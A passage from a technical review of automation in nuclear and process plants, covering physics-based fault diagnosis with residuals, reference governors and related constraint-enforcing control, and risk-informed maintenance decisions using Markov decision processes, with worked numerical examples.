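Now let the pipe leak 1 kilogram a second between the heater and meter B. Meter A reads 10 and meter B reads 9, but the heater still receives the flow that meter A reports, so only the mass balance fails. The readings would be exactly the same if there were no leak and meter B simply read 9 by mistake. A third flow meter, C, placed directly after B, separates the two cases:

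| Fault | Mass (A − B) | Pressure | Heat | Added balance (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter A is wrong | disturbed | disturbed | disturbed | zero |
| Meter B is wrong | disturbed | zero | zero | disturbed |
| Pipe leaks between heater and B | disturbed | zero | zero | zero |
| Heater is partly blocked | zero | disturbed | zero | zero |
| A thermometer is wrong | zero | zero | disturbed | zero |
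| Meter C is wrong | zero | zero | zero | disturbed |

Other ambiguities remain. A faulty pressure gauge gives the same pattern as a blocked heater. A leak upstream of the heater gives the same pattern as an error in meter A, because the heater receives less water than the meter shows.

Additional equations can sometimes distinguish faults without a new sensor. In *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014), three residuals were enough to identify leaks and flow-meter faults, but not to distinguish pump faults from pressure-sensor faults. Adding equations made that distinction possible, assuming only one fault was present.

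The table also relies on residuals that stay at zero. A small error in meter A might disturb the mass balance but remain within the noise of the pressure and heat balances, and the pattern would look like a leak. Several faults at once can produce a pattern that matches no single row, and at Texas City at least four instruments were wrong or out of use.

Engineers can use the same reasoning to decide where to put sensors. *Process-Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration* (Vilim, 2022) describes an optimisation that searches for the cheapest set of sensors that can diagnose a given list of faults.

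### Tests on real and simulated faults

Argonne took part in all the tests of PRO-AID described below. The most demanding test used records from a working pressurised-water reactor. Nguyen and colleagues studied its feedwater heaters, which warm water on its way to the steam generators. They fitted their models to readings from a start-up, between 40 and 100 percent power, then compared the models' predictions with readings from the following days. Heat transfer in two heaters had fallen below the predicted level.

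The program left two possible explanations: a loss of performance inside both heaters, such as from deposits on the tubes, or a fault in the reading of the total feedwater flow. The researchers favoured deposits because they thought a meter was unlikely to drift for 17 days and then stabilise. The plant operator confirmed that both heaters had behaved abnormally, but the exact cause stayed unclear. The result was still useful because PRO-AID had detected a real anomaly without prior information about it and had narrowed the possible causes.

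Because sensors were missing, the researchers could model only the three drain pumps and two of the four heaters, and none of the three feed pumps. They listed 19 possible faults in the two heaters and their sensors. In their table, only seven of the 19 have a pattern that no other fault shares. Each drain pump had a single residual, so the program could detect a fault there but could not tell whether the pump or a sensor was at fault.

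Nguyen and colleagues also added artificial errors to real readings. PRO-AID uniquely identified an error of 3 °C in one heater's inlet thermometer. For the same error in the outlet thermometer, it narrowed the cause to three possibilities.

At Argonne's sodium test facility, operators added 10 °C to the signal of a thermocouple, an electrical temperature sensor, in a loop that purifies liquid sodium. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) reports that five residuals moved about a minute later and that the pattern pointed to that thermocouple alone. Most of the delay came from the statistical test, which registers a change only once noise is an unlikely explanation. The experiment used a real facility but covered only one artificial fault.

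Two accounts of feedwater pumps, which may share some data, report no wrong diagnoses. *A physics-based parametric regression approach for feedwater pump system diagnosis* covers two events from plant data, a pump fault and a loss of performance, and reports that the method still worked when the plant's power changed. In Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML Feedwater Pump-Motor Set*, the program identified errors of 2 percent that researchers had added to archived flow and motor-power readings. In a blind test, it also diagnosed an increase in bearing friction that had reduced the pump set's efficiency by about 1.6 percent.

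The largest set consisted of 20 faults that Argonne National Laboratory simulated in a reactor's chemical and volume control system, which regulates the amount of coolant and supplies water to the pump seals. The program identified the faulty component in some cases and only a region in others. With the available pressure sensors, it could identify one failed flow-control valve. When the researchers removed a sensor at the inlet of the next component, the program could only highlight a longer stretch of the loop.

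The evidence on false alarms is thin. Nguyen and colleagues call the false-positive rate "negligible" in the test with the inlet thermometer but give no figure, and none of these accounts reports how many false alarms the program produced over months of normal operation. A plant would need that number because it affects how long operators keep trusting the alerts. There were also too few real faults to estimate accuracy. Even ten correct diagnoses in ten attempts would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true error rate of about one in four.

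### Physics-based and learned diagnosis

PRO-AID's main practical advantage is that it needs no library of recorded faults. It can also handle changes in operating conditions better than a purely learned model, because a mass balance holds at half power as well as at full power, while a learned model may raise false alarms outside the range of its training data. Engineers can also work out in advance which faults they will not be able to tell apart with the available sensors.

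Supporters of learned classifiers reply that physical models take effort to build and miss whatever their equations leave out. *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022) argues that data-based methods are faster, more accurate and easier to scale than those based on models or expert rules. Argonne partly agrees. It prefers learned models where the physics is too complex to describe accurately enough, and it uses one to predict how much moisture the steam carries out of a boiling-water reactor.

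In *Online and Offline Fault Detection and Diagnostics in a Nuclear Power Plant Condenser* (2024), Ifeanyi and Coble trained a neural network classifier to recognise fouling, the build-up of deposits in condenser tubes. The network used only temperature and pressure, whereas the feedwater-heater model of Nguyen and colleagues requires at least six measurements. The classifier detected fouling consistently, though false alarms were possible around the time the plant's condition changed.

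However, all the data came from a simulator, and fouling was the only fault. The network's classes were degrees of fouling, so if a thermometer had drifted, it could only have classified the condenser as healthy or fouled. Argonne's tests did not run a learned classifier on the same faults as PRO-AID, so they cannot establish which is more accurate.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) combines the two approaches. Engineers specify which parts of the system each residual should cover, and machine learning supplies the relation between the readings. The reasoning from residuals to suspects is much the same as in PRO-AID, but nobody has to write the physical equations.

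*PIA* (2026) uses a language model to write the equations. Given a description of the plant's pumps, tanks, valves and control rules, the model proposes between 4 and 24 residuals, which then run without it. A test on plant data comes in between and rejects relations that hold in textbooks but not in that plant. A perfectly correct mass balance may fail the test, for instance, if one of its meters has always read low. (In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) the language model picks the fault itself, a use that belongs with the later tests of such models.)

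*OperAItor* also compares how well programs rank suspected faults in its simulated process. At the monitor's first alarm, a diagnoser based on simple rules of thumb ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios. All three methods had a true fault among their top three suspects in every scenario. An operator who saw only the rule-based diagnoser's top suspect would have started with the wrong fault in six scenarios, so the display should include the alternatives.

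### What an operator can check

With principal component analysis or MSET, an operator can see which readings contributed most to the alarm and compare them with other instruments. This is enough to confirm that something is abnormal, but the operator still has to find the cause.

PRO-AID gives the operator more information. Its output can include the disturbed balances and the sensors that feed them, and an operator can check a simple mass balance in a minute with a calculator. But the disturbed balances are only part of the evidence for a diagnosis. In the sodium test, the faulty thermocouple and one flow meter both fed all five disturbed residuals. To see why the program ruled out the flow meter, an operator would also need the residuals that had stayed at zero.

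Dave and colleagues connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, so that operators could ask questions in ordinary language. GPT-4 correctly reported the faulty thermocouple and the residuals involved. For a healthy thermocouple, it described the readings as increasingly inconsistent but then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right but did not follow from the reasons given, so operators should be able to check the balances and readings themselves instead of relying on the explanation.

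A learned classifier usually gives a label, such as "fouled", and a score. Some programs also highlight the readings that influenced the result, but those readings may not be symptoms of the fault. The operator can check the label by reading a separate instrument or inspecting the equipment, but a fast upset may not leave time for either.

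## Keeping a reactor within limits: the reference governor

A diagnosis program can detect a fouled heat exchanger, but it does not stop anyone from commanding more than the exchanger can still deliver. Constraint-enforcing control is meant to keep such commands from taking effect by checking each command first.

Many nuclear reactors were built to run at constant full power, but with more wind and solar power on the grid, their owners increasingly want to vary their output. Each change shifts temperatures throughout the plant, and operators have to manage it carefully. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), from the Argonne group that developed PRO-AID, set out to automate the routine part of that work in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*.

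### Two layers of control

The study concerns a hypothetical reactor that produces 320 megawatts of heat, uses pebble fuel, and is cooled by molten fluoride salt. The coolant passes its heat to a second loop of salt. The American company Kairos Power is developing a reactor of this type. The study used a detailed simulator because no such plant existed to test.

The lower layer has three ordinary control loops. One sets the reactor's power by speeding up or slowing down the chain reaction. The other two adjust the pumps to hold the temperatures of the salt entering and leaving the core. Three actuators can hold only three quantities, so the temperatures in the second coolant loop drift whenever the power changes. This drift matters because the rate at which hot salt corrodes metal depends strongly on temperature, and repeated temperature swings fatigue the pipes.

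The upper, supervisory layer receives a request for a new power level and passes all, part or none of the change to the lower layer as a setpoint. It never moves an actuator itself. An algorithm called a reference governor decides how much of the change to pass on. *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors* explains that a governor changes a command only when it predicts a violation, and then as little as possible.

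Dave and colleagues did not intend the governor as a safety system. Its limits lie inside the normal operating range, and a separate protection system still trips the reactor if conditions leave that range.

### The rule and an example

At each time step t the governor calculates

v(t) = v(t−1) + k [r(t) − v(t−1)]

where r is the request, v is the command it passes on, and k is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which the predicted outputs stay within their limits. If k is 1, the governor accepts the request. If k is 0, it refuses the change and repeats the previous command.

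Suppose a heater's temperature moves at each step by one tenth of its distance from the command, and may rise by at most 2 degrees a step. The temperature and the last command are both 300 degrees, and an operator requests 340. Passing on the full request would raise the temperature by 4 degrees in one step. The highest permitted command is 320, since a tenth of 20 degrees is 2. The command can therefore rise by 20 of the 40 degrees requested, so k is 0.5. At the next step the temperature is 302 and the highest permitted command is 322. The command can rise by 2 of the remaining 20 degrees, so k is 0.1.

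| Step | Temperature before | k | Command passed on | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.5 | 320 | 2 |
| 2 | 302 | 0.1 | 322 | 2 |
| 3 | 304 | 0.11 | 324 | 2 |
| 10 | 318 | 0.5 | 338 | 2 |
| 11 | 320 | 1 | 340 | 2 |
| 12 | 322 | 1 | 340 | 1.8 |

The heater comes within 2 degrees of the requested temperature after 32 steps, compared with 29 without the governor, so keeping the limit adds very little time.

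The heater's steepest rise always comes in the first step after a command, so the governor needs to check only that step. In a reactor, the worst moment may come minutes later, so the governor simulates the plant far into the future with the candidate command held constant. It accepts the command only if no predicted value crosses a limit.

When a request covers several setpoints, the simple rule applies the same k to all of them, so a limit that blocks one change also holds back the rest. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022), a companion study of a simulated molten-salt loop, uses a variant that optimises the setpoints together without tying them to a single k.

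### The model and the states nobody can measure

The governor needs a model that runs fast enough to test commands at every step. Dave and colleagues built one using dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear equation to records of a system's behavior.

The heater shows how the fitting works. Suppose that an engineer does not know the one-tenth rule and has only two records: a temperature of 300 with a command of 320 led to 302, and a temperature of 302 with a command of 322 led to 304. The engineer looks for numbers a and b such that

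next temperature = a × temperature + b × command.

Only a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 fit both records, and they reproduce the one-tenth rule. For the reactor, a list of 13 quantities replaces the single temperature, and tables of numbers replace a and b. The records came from 22 simulated power changes. No tables fit every record exactly, so the method takes the closest fit and keeps only the strongest patterns in the data.

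The researchers had 102 quantities to choose from. They chose eight flows, pressures and temperatures in advance, then used a search procedure to help pick five more. Three of those five were concentrations of delayed neutron precursors, which are fission products that release neutrons some time after fission and so affect how the power responds. Instruments cannot measure these concentrations directly.

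An unscented Kalman filter estimates the precursors instead. It takes a small set of possible reactor states, runs each through the equations for the chain reaction, compares the resulting power with the measured power, and corrects its estimate according to the difference. When the researchers added noise to the power signal, the precursor estimates stayed accurate, but the estimate of reactivity, which describes how strongly the chain reaction is growing or shrinking, became much worse. Reactivity would therefore have been a poor choice for the governor's model.

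### A 40 percent power reduction

Dave and colleagues simulated a request to cut power from 100 to 60 percent at 5 percent a minute. With only the lower layer running, the temperatures at the core's inlet and outlet stayed within 1 °C of their normal values. In the second loop, the salt entering the heat exchanger cooled by about 2.2 °C, and the salt leaving it warmed by about 6 °C.

The researchers then added the governor with three limits. The salt entering the exchanger had to stay above 428.23 °C, the salt leaving it had to stay below 474.43 °C, and the power could change by no more than 16 megawatts a minute, which is 5 percent of full power. The upper temperature limit had no effect. After about 347 seconds, the governor stopped the power reduction to keep the entering salt above its limit. The salt was still hotter than the limit, but the effect of earlier power changes had yet to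 reach it, so it went on cooling and settled at about the limit.

The temperature stayed within bounds because the reactor's power did not fall as far as the grid request required. At 5 percent a minute, the power can have fallen by at most 29 percentage points in 347 seconds, so it stayed at 71 percent or more while the requested level continued down to 60 percent.

At 700 seconds the researchers loosened the temperature limit by lowering it 0.25 °C. The governor immediately resumed the power reduction, within the permitted rate, and later stopped it again. The test showed that a limit can change during a manoeuvre. However, the study did not test tightening a limit, which is harder and which a diagnosis program would more often need to do if it found that a component had degraded.

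In another run, the researchers added noise of up to about 0.5 °C to the temperature readings and set the governor to allow for it. Even the noisy readings stayed on the safe side of the limit, but the governor permitted a smaller power reduction because the extra margin took up almost a quarter of the 2.2 °C swing.

These results come from one manoeuvre on one simulator. The test included some modelling error, because the governor's commands went to the detailed simulator rather than the simplified model. But the simplified model was trained on data from that same simulator, so predicting the simulator's behaviour was easier than predicting a real plant's would be.

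### Why the limits should hold

Mathematicians can prove that a reference governor never breaks a limit, provided that certain conditions hold. Before it passes on a command, the governor checks that holding this command forever would cause no violation. At the next step, holding it is therefore still safe, so k = 0 is always available, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) gives a proof that allows for bounded errors. The conditions are:

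- At the start, there is a command that would keep the plant within its limits if held.
- The lower layer is stable, so the plant settles when the command is constant.
- Errors in the model, the measurements and the estimated states stay within bounds that the designer has stated.
- Nobody tightens a limit so far that the last command no longer satisfies it.
- The prediction reaches far enough ahead.

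Nobody can calculate an infinite future, but for some systems a finite number of steps is enough. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) cites a 1991 result that this holds for a stable linear system whose internal state can be inferred from its outputs, if the designer slightly tightens the limit on the value at which the plant settles.

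The heater is designed to satisfy every condition. The researchers fitted a single linear model to the simulated reactor, which is nonlinear, so whether the reactor meets the third condition depends on the actual size of the model's errors.

### Predictive control and barrier functions

A governor only trims requests that come from somewhere else, while model predictive control also computes the actions itself. It simulates many sequences of future actions, picks the one that best meets a goal within the limits, carries out the first action, then takes new measurements and starts again.

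The French reactor company Framatome uses this method in an advisory system for pressurised-water reactors. Dupré and Grossetête (2026) explain in *The OAPS solution* that operators control how power is distributed between the top and bottom of the core by injecting fresh or borated water, which takes 5 to 15 minutes to have an effect. An operator who does not anticipate the delay can set off oscillations. In one simulation, the system cancelled an oscillation about 50 percent faster than the standard strategy by temporarily increasing the power imbalance. A reference governor could not have produced that strategy, because it can only move a command towards the request.

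The search takes computing time. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) addresses this for the model behind Framatome's system, because the system has to respond quickly to last-minute grid requests. The limits are conditions in the search, so the chosen plan stays within them if the model is accurate and the search finds a plan that meets them. To guarantee this for all later steps, a designer has to prove that an acceptable plan will always exist.

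Control barrier functions work from the present state and need no long prediction. The designer defines a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. The closer the plant comes to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. A safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one that the ordinary controller wanted.

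Suppose the heater's limit is now a maximum temperature of 330 degrees, h is the remaining margin, and the margin may shrink by at most a fifth at each step. The governor passes the request for 340 degrees unchanged until the temperature reaches 320. At 325 degrees the margin is 5, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree in the next step, and the highest permitted command is 335. At 330 degrees the highest permitted command is 330, so the temperature never crosses the limit.

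A valid barrier function gives a guarantee as strong as the governor's. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that, under certain mathematical conditions, the filter always finds a permitted action and keeps the plant in the safe region indefinitely. But the function is valid only if, at every point in the region, some available action satisfies the inequality. The simple margin used here would fail this test for a heater that kept warming for several minutes after its power was cut.

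The method's main drawback is the difficulty of finding a valid function, according to both *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025). The latter adds that approximate functions may carry no formal guarantee, particularly when actuators have limited strength, as all real ones do. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which the filter can make a plant settle at an unwanted point or cycle indefinitely, even inside the safe region.

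| | Reference governor | Model predictive control | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | a setpoint for existing controllers | a sequence of actions | the permitted action closest to the controller's |
| What it guarantees | limits hold at all later steps | the plan meets the limits; later steps need a further proof | the plant stays in the safe region |
| What it assumes | stable lower layer, bounded errors, an acceptable first command | accurate model, a solution found in time | accurate model, a valid function, sufficiently strong actuators |

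The governor is the easiest of the three to add to a plant that already has well-tuned control loops, because engineers can leave those loops as they are.

### How the guarantee breaks

If the heater actually moves by 0.15 of its distance from the command instead of 0.1, the governor's first command of 320 raises the temperature by 3 degrees and breaks the limit. A similar model error broke a limit on Argonne's simulated reactor. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), the governor used a learned model of the plant to keep salt leaving the heat exchanger below 890 kelvin. It altered the requested power as intended, but the model slightly underestimated the temperature during power changes, so the altered command broke the limit in the detailed simulator.

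A designer can allow for such errors in advance. If the heater's governor is designed for any rate up to 0.15, its first command is about 313 degrees, which is safe but slower than necessary if the true rate is 0.1. For complicated systems, the governor may have to test a command against thousands of possible disturbances. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) shows that parallel processors can do this in real time, although the resulting guarantee is probabilistic. A neural network can replace the calculation and needs less computation, but *A Machine Learning-Based Reference Governor for Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that its approximation errors remove the theoretical guarantee.

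Plants also change with age. Dave and colleagues kept their model fixed and acknowledged that it could become inaccurate over weeks or months as fuel is used up or deposits form. A program can keep updating its model from new measurements, but then a command that was acceptable under the old model may not be under the new one, and the proof that k = 0 is always safe no longer holds.

Tightening a limit causes the same difficulty. Suppose that after the heater's first step, at 302 degrees with the command at 320, an engineer reduces the permitted rise from 2 degrees to 1. Holding the command at 320 would raise the temperature by 1.8 degrees. The command would have to drop to 312, but the formula only gives values between 320 and the request of 340, so no value of k works.

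Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, remove this restriction. Their governor searches a wider range of commands, including values below the previous one, and would find 312. If no command satisfies every limit, it mainly minimizes the predicted violation. They tested it only in simulation and claim no guarantee. Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, instead build a governor from barrier functions and guarantee that a permitted command will exist at every later step.

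A failed sensor is harder to deal with because the governor then predicts from a false state. If the heater is at 300 degrees but its thermometer reads 310, the governor permits a command of 330 and the real temperature rises by 3 degrees. A thermometer stuck at 300 would be harmless in this example, since the governor would never allow a command above 320. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the error. A margin for noise does not protect against a fault larger than the margin.

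Dave and colleagues propose using a diagnosis program to detect when a thermocouple has degraded, so that the governor can widen its margin. This helps only if the diagnosis arrives in time and identifies the right sensor. The control loops below the governor may also rely on the faulty reading, so the trip needs its own sensors, for the same reason that the drum's alarm needed its own transmitter. In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) planned separate systems for reactor protection and plant control at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and reserved the newer control methods for functions unrelated to safety.

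### Tests on hardware

In January 2026, researchers in Bochum and Bratislava published *A Feasibility Condition for the Governor-based Tuning of Explicit MPC*, which describes a governor that adjusts the behaviour of a predictive controller regulating a flow. A governor can issue a command for which the controller has no solution, so the researchers derived a condition that rules this out and tested the resulting algorithm on a laboratory hydraulic plant.

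A test on a working reactor followed in July. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, through a cloud service in Virginia. The computers sent instructions for moving an auxiliary control rod, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The team began with a conventional automatic control loop and then added a learned controller. The reactor's own safety systems could overrule either one throughout the test.

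The work on PUR-1 shows that remote software can make small power corrections on a real reactor. It is weak evidence that software can enforce constraints, because the aim was to smooth out small fluctuations, and the laboratory's announcement mentions no test in which software had to refuse a command. Researchers could run such a test more safely on an electrically heated rig with no nuclear fuel. *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (2026) describes a rig of this kind with three coolant loops, but its model had been trained on a simulation of the rig and not yet used with the hardware.

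### What the operator sees and who sets the limits

With a reference governor, the software may block a change that the operator requests, whereas in the four arrangements described in the first section, the software proposes or acts and the person may be able to stop it. An operator who does not know that the software has blocked a change may conclude that the control system has failed.

In the simulated power reduction, the governor intervened while the temperature was still within its limit, so an operator looking only at the current temperature would have seen nothing wrong. The display should therefore show the operator's request beside the command the governor passed on, name the limit that caused the change, and plot the predicted path of the limited quantity under both the request and the command. Framatome's advisory system already does part of this by drawing past measurements as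 solid lines and predictions as dashed lines. It also prompts the operator for a new action at most once every ten minutes. The developers tested the basic version in 2023 with two certified operators, which is too few to establish how well operators in general would understand it.

If the governor can no longer satisfy every limit and is only reducing the violation, the operator should get an alarm, since the plant is about to leave its permitted range. As with a diagnosis, the operator also needs to know which readings the prediction relies on.

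Dave and colleagues let the operator bypass the governor and command the lower layer directly. The bypass is useful when the model or a sensor is wrong, but operators are more likely to leave the governor off if it often blocks reasonable requests. The crews at Texas City put the level valve in manual for a similar reason. A plant should record each bypass and investigate frequent ones.

Their design also lets an operator or a diagnosis program change a limit during operation, but the two should not have equal powers over every limit. Cetiner and Ramuhalli require an autonomous reactor to obey its technical specifications, which include its safety limits and the settings that protect them. In the United States these specifications are part of the operating licence, so neither an operator nor a program may relax them from the control room.

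Engineers have more freedom in setting limits that only reduce wear, and can approve different values in advance for different conditions. In one of Framatome's simulations, widening the permitted power imbalance at half power cut the injected water by about 25 percent. A diagnosis program could reasonably tighten a wear limit on its own, provided that the governor first checks that a safe command still exists and the operator sees the change. Loosening a wear limit should require approval from someone who can check the equipment, because a mistaken diagnosis would otherwise remove the margin just when the plant needed it.

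## Automated maintenance decisions and their effect on protection

A reference governor can reduce the strain on a worn heat exchanger, but someone still has to decide when to repair it. Software can support that decision by estimating the exchanger's present condition from its symptoms, calculating how long it is likely to last under a given load, and comparing the costs of continuing, reducing the load and repairing. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an error in the estimated condition carries through to the decision.

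A project led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attempted all three steps with US Department of Energy funding from 2019 to 2022. The proposal, *Design of Risk-informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactor* (Golay, Kang and colleagues, 2019), described software that would take routine control actions under an operator's oversight and offer the operator specific options in more complicated situations. Its possible actions ranged from small control changes to shutting down and replacing equipment.

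### Diagnosing a fan motor

The team built three simulated plants: a two-loop household water-heating system, a sodium-cooled reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat, and a version of that reactor that makes both electricity and hydrogen. For diagnosis, the team used a real machine, the electric motor of a cooling-tower fan at MIT's cogeneration plant.

Golay, Kang and colleagues, in *Design of Risk-Informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactors*, describe the diagnosis program as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and symptoms with a probability for each link. The network covers eight faults, including misalignment, too little grease in the bearing and a bent shaft. It also covers four symptoms, which are a hot motor, a hot bearing, noise and vibration. The team took the links from the troubleshooting chart in the motor's manual and refined them with the plant's engineers.

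In the team's example, the bearing is hot and noisy, but the motor is cool and vibrates little. The engineers ranked misalignment as the most likely cause of a hot, noisy bearing. However, misalignment also causes vibration, and in this network lack of grease does not, so the program calculates a 99.33 percent probability that the bearing is severely short of grease.

That figure looks more precise than the information behind it justifies. The engineers gave only rankings, for example that misalignment and lack of grease are the most common faults. The team turned these rankings into numbers, including a 10 percent probability that a motor is severely short of grease before any symptoms are considered. If the true figure were one motor in a thousand and the rest of the network stayed the same, the same symptoms would imply a probability of about 57 percent. A technician should still check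 the grease first, but a 57 percent probability is a much weaker reason to stop the fan.

The team used rankings because it had little other information. Golay (2020) called the lack of real, useful data the project's "no.1 challenge" in a progress report, *Design of Risk-Informed Autonomous Operation for Advanced Reactors*. Zhao, Wang and Golay, in *Bayesian Network–Based Fault Diagnostic System for Nuclear Power Plant Assets*, applied the method to a centrifugal pump as well and again noted the shortage of data. A Bayesian network lets engineers replace their guesses with failure records as these accumulate.

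### From condition to remaining life

For its main estimate of remaining life, the team chose the steam generators of the simulated reactor, where hot sodium boils water through the walls of metal tubes. If a tube breaks, water meets sodium and the two react violently. The team judged that the main threat was creep, the slow, permanent stretching of hot metal under stress. It used a standard formula:

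time to failure in hours = 10^(P/T − 20)

where T is the temperature in kelvin and P, the Larson-Miller parameter, depends on the material and the stress. As an illustration, let P be 20,000. At 800 kelvin a new tube lasts 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 810 kelvin it lasts about 49,000 hours. A temperature reading that is wrong by 10 degrees can therefore roughly double or halve the estimated life.

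The method then adds up damage. A tube that has spent 40,000 hours at 800 kelvin has used 40 percent of its life. The remaining 60 percent is 60,000 hours at 800 kelvin or about 29,000 hours at 810, so a remaining-life estimate means little without a description of how the plant will run. Since neither P nor T is known exactly, the team's program draws many possible values of each and counts how often the damage reaches 100 percent before a given date. This gives a probability of failure by that date, which is used in the next step.

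Ordinary readings would not show how much life the tubes have already used. When Golay and colleagues added creep to their plant simulation, the pressure drop across the tubes stayed at 520 pascals until the tubes' diameter had grown by about 15 percent, whereas real creep would change the diameter by only a few percent. They concluded that the simulation did not need a detailed model of creep. It also follows that a diagnosis program relying on that pressure drop would miss the damage. Someone has to inspect the tubes, and the team's method assumes that inspection supplies the starting figure.

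### Continuing, reducing load or repairing

Suppose that a pump may fail in the next 30 days. A failure would cost 500,000 dollars and a planned repair costs 30,000. Running at reduced load costs 15,000 in lost production and halves the risk. These figures are illustrative, and the repair is assumed to remove the risk completely. The expected costs in dollars are:

| | 5% chance of failure | 6% | 8% |
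|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 25,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Reduce load | 27,500 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Repair now | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Repair is cheapest at a probability of 8 percent and continuing is cheapest at 5 percent, so an error of three percentage points in the diagnosis reverses the decision. Such an error costs little on average near the threshold. If the estimate is 5 percent and the true probability is 8 percent, continuing wastes an expected 10,000 dollars, compared with 120,000 dollars if the true probability is 30 percent.

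Reducing the load is never the cheapest choice at these prices, because all three options cost the same at 6 percent. If reducing the load cost 10,000 dollars instead of 15,000, it would be cheapest between 4 and 8 percent.

The table also stops at day 30, although a plant that continues still has a worn pump on day 31. To plan further ahead, the project used a Markov decision process. Engineers list the states the plant can be in, the possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state, such as income from electricity or the cost of a breakdown. The program works backwards from the end of the period, using

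value of a state = reward now + discount × expected value of the next state under the best action.

The discount gives later rewards less weight. The best action in each state has the highest expected value. Choosing it may mean giving up income now to avoid a likely breakdown later.

### What the decision program chose

The team simulated a pipe break in the water-heating system. The program could restore the water by releasing a backup tank, at a cost of 0.1, or by starting an emergency pump, at a cost of 1. According to Golay and colleagues, the resulting strategy agreed with human logic. In the reactor simulation, the program ran the reactor at full power for two periods and then at 90 percent for two, when protecting the steam generator and a pump motor was worth more than the lost electricity.

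In the version that also made hydrogen, the program could send all the steam to electricity production or divert 10 or 15 percent of it to hydrogen, but the valves could fail each time they moved. It made hydrogen until 15:00, then switched entirely to electricity when its price rose. Hydrogen was worth more again in the evening, but the program left the valves alone because the gain was smaller than the risk of moving them.

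*Decision-making based on Markov decision process in integrated artificial reasoning framework* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example with all its numbers. A feedwater pump's motor is healthy, in danger or failed, and the plant can run at 100 or 80 percent power for four periods. The reward per period is 1 at full power and 0.8 at reduced power, and the penalty for a failed motor is 100.

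| Rate of wear | Healthy motor becomes endangered in one period, at 100% power | The same at 80% power | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 0.1% | full power throughout |
| Fast | 40% | 30% | begin switching to 80%, with full power in the last period if the motor is still healthy |

The example shows that the method responds sensibly to a change in the prognosis, but not that the prognosis is right. One of the paper's peer reviewers, Elvan Sahin, asked whether the probabilities came from data, experts or simulations, and noted that the paper did not acknowledge any limitations.

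The rewards matter as much as the probabilities. In a single period, running at 80 percent gives up 0.2 to reduce the risk of a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the loss were 20 instead, the cut would have to exceed one percentage point. Warns, Amin Shah and colleagues (2023), members of the same project, wrote in *An Interpretation of the Bellman Equation for Risk-Informed Decision Making* that designers set rewards by hand, typically with much arbitrary tuning to get the decisions they want. A program tuned this way will naturally seem to agree with human logic, so an operator who reviews its advice should be able to see and change the assumed rewards and losses.

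### When the condition is uncertain

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the plant's present state is known, but nobody knows for certain whether a bearing inside a closed housing is worn. A partially observable Markov decision process instead uses a set of probabilities, such as 50 percent sound and 50 percent worn, which engineers call a belief. Each new reading changes the belief, and the program searches for the best action for each belief.

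In the pump example, suppose the chance of failure within 30 days is 2 percent if the bearing is sound and 14 percent if it is worn. If both conditions are equally likely, the overall chance is 8 percent and repair is the cheapest option. High vibration occurs with 80 percent of worn bearings and 20 percent of sound ones. A high reading therefore raises the probability of wear to 80 percent and the chance of failure to 11.6 percent, which strengthens the case for repair. A normal reading lowers the chance of failure to 4.4 percent, and the pump should keep running.

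The method can also calculate whether more information is worth its cost. After a 3,000-dollar inspection that reveals the bearing's condition, the plant can repair the bearing for 30,000 dollars if it is worn or keep running it at an expected cost of 10,000 if it is sound. The average cost, including the inspection, is 23,000 dollars, compared with 30,000 for repairing at once. Inspecting first is the cheapest option, but a program that could choose only among continuing, reducing load and repairing would miss it.

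In *Markov Decision Processes for Intelligent, Risk-Informed Asset-Management Decision-Making*, Grabaskas, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use Argonne's diagnosis program PRO-AID to estimate how likely each component is to be healthy, degraded or failed. Reliability models provide the initial probabilities, PRO-AID updates them from sensor readings, and the reliability models carry the updated values forward to the next step. The researchers demonstrated the approach on the feedwater system of a gas-cooled reactor design.

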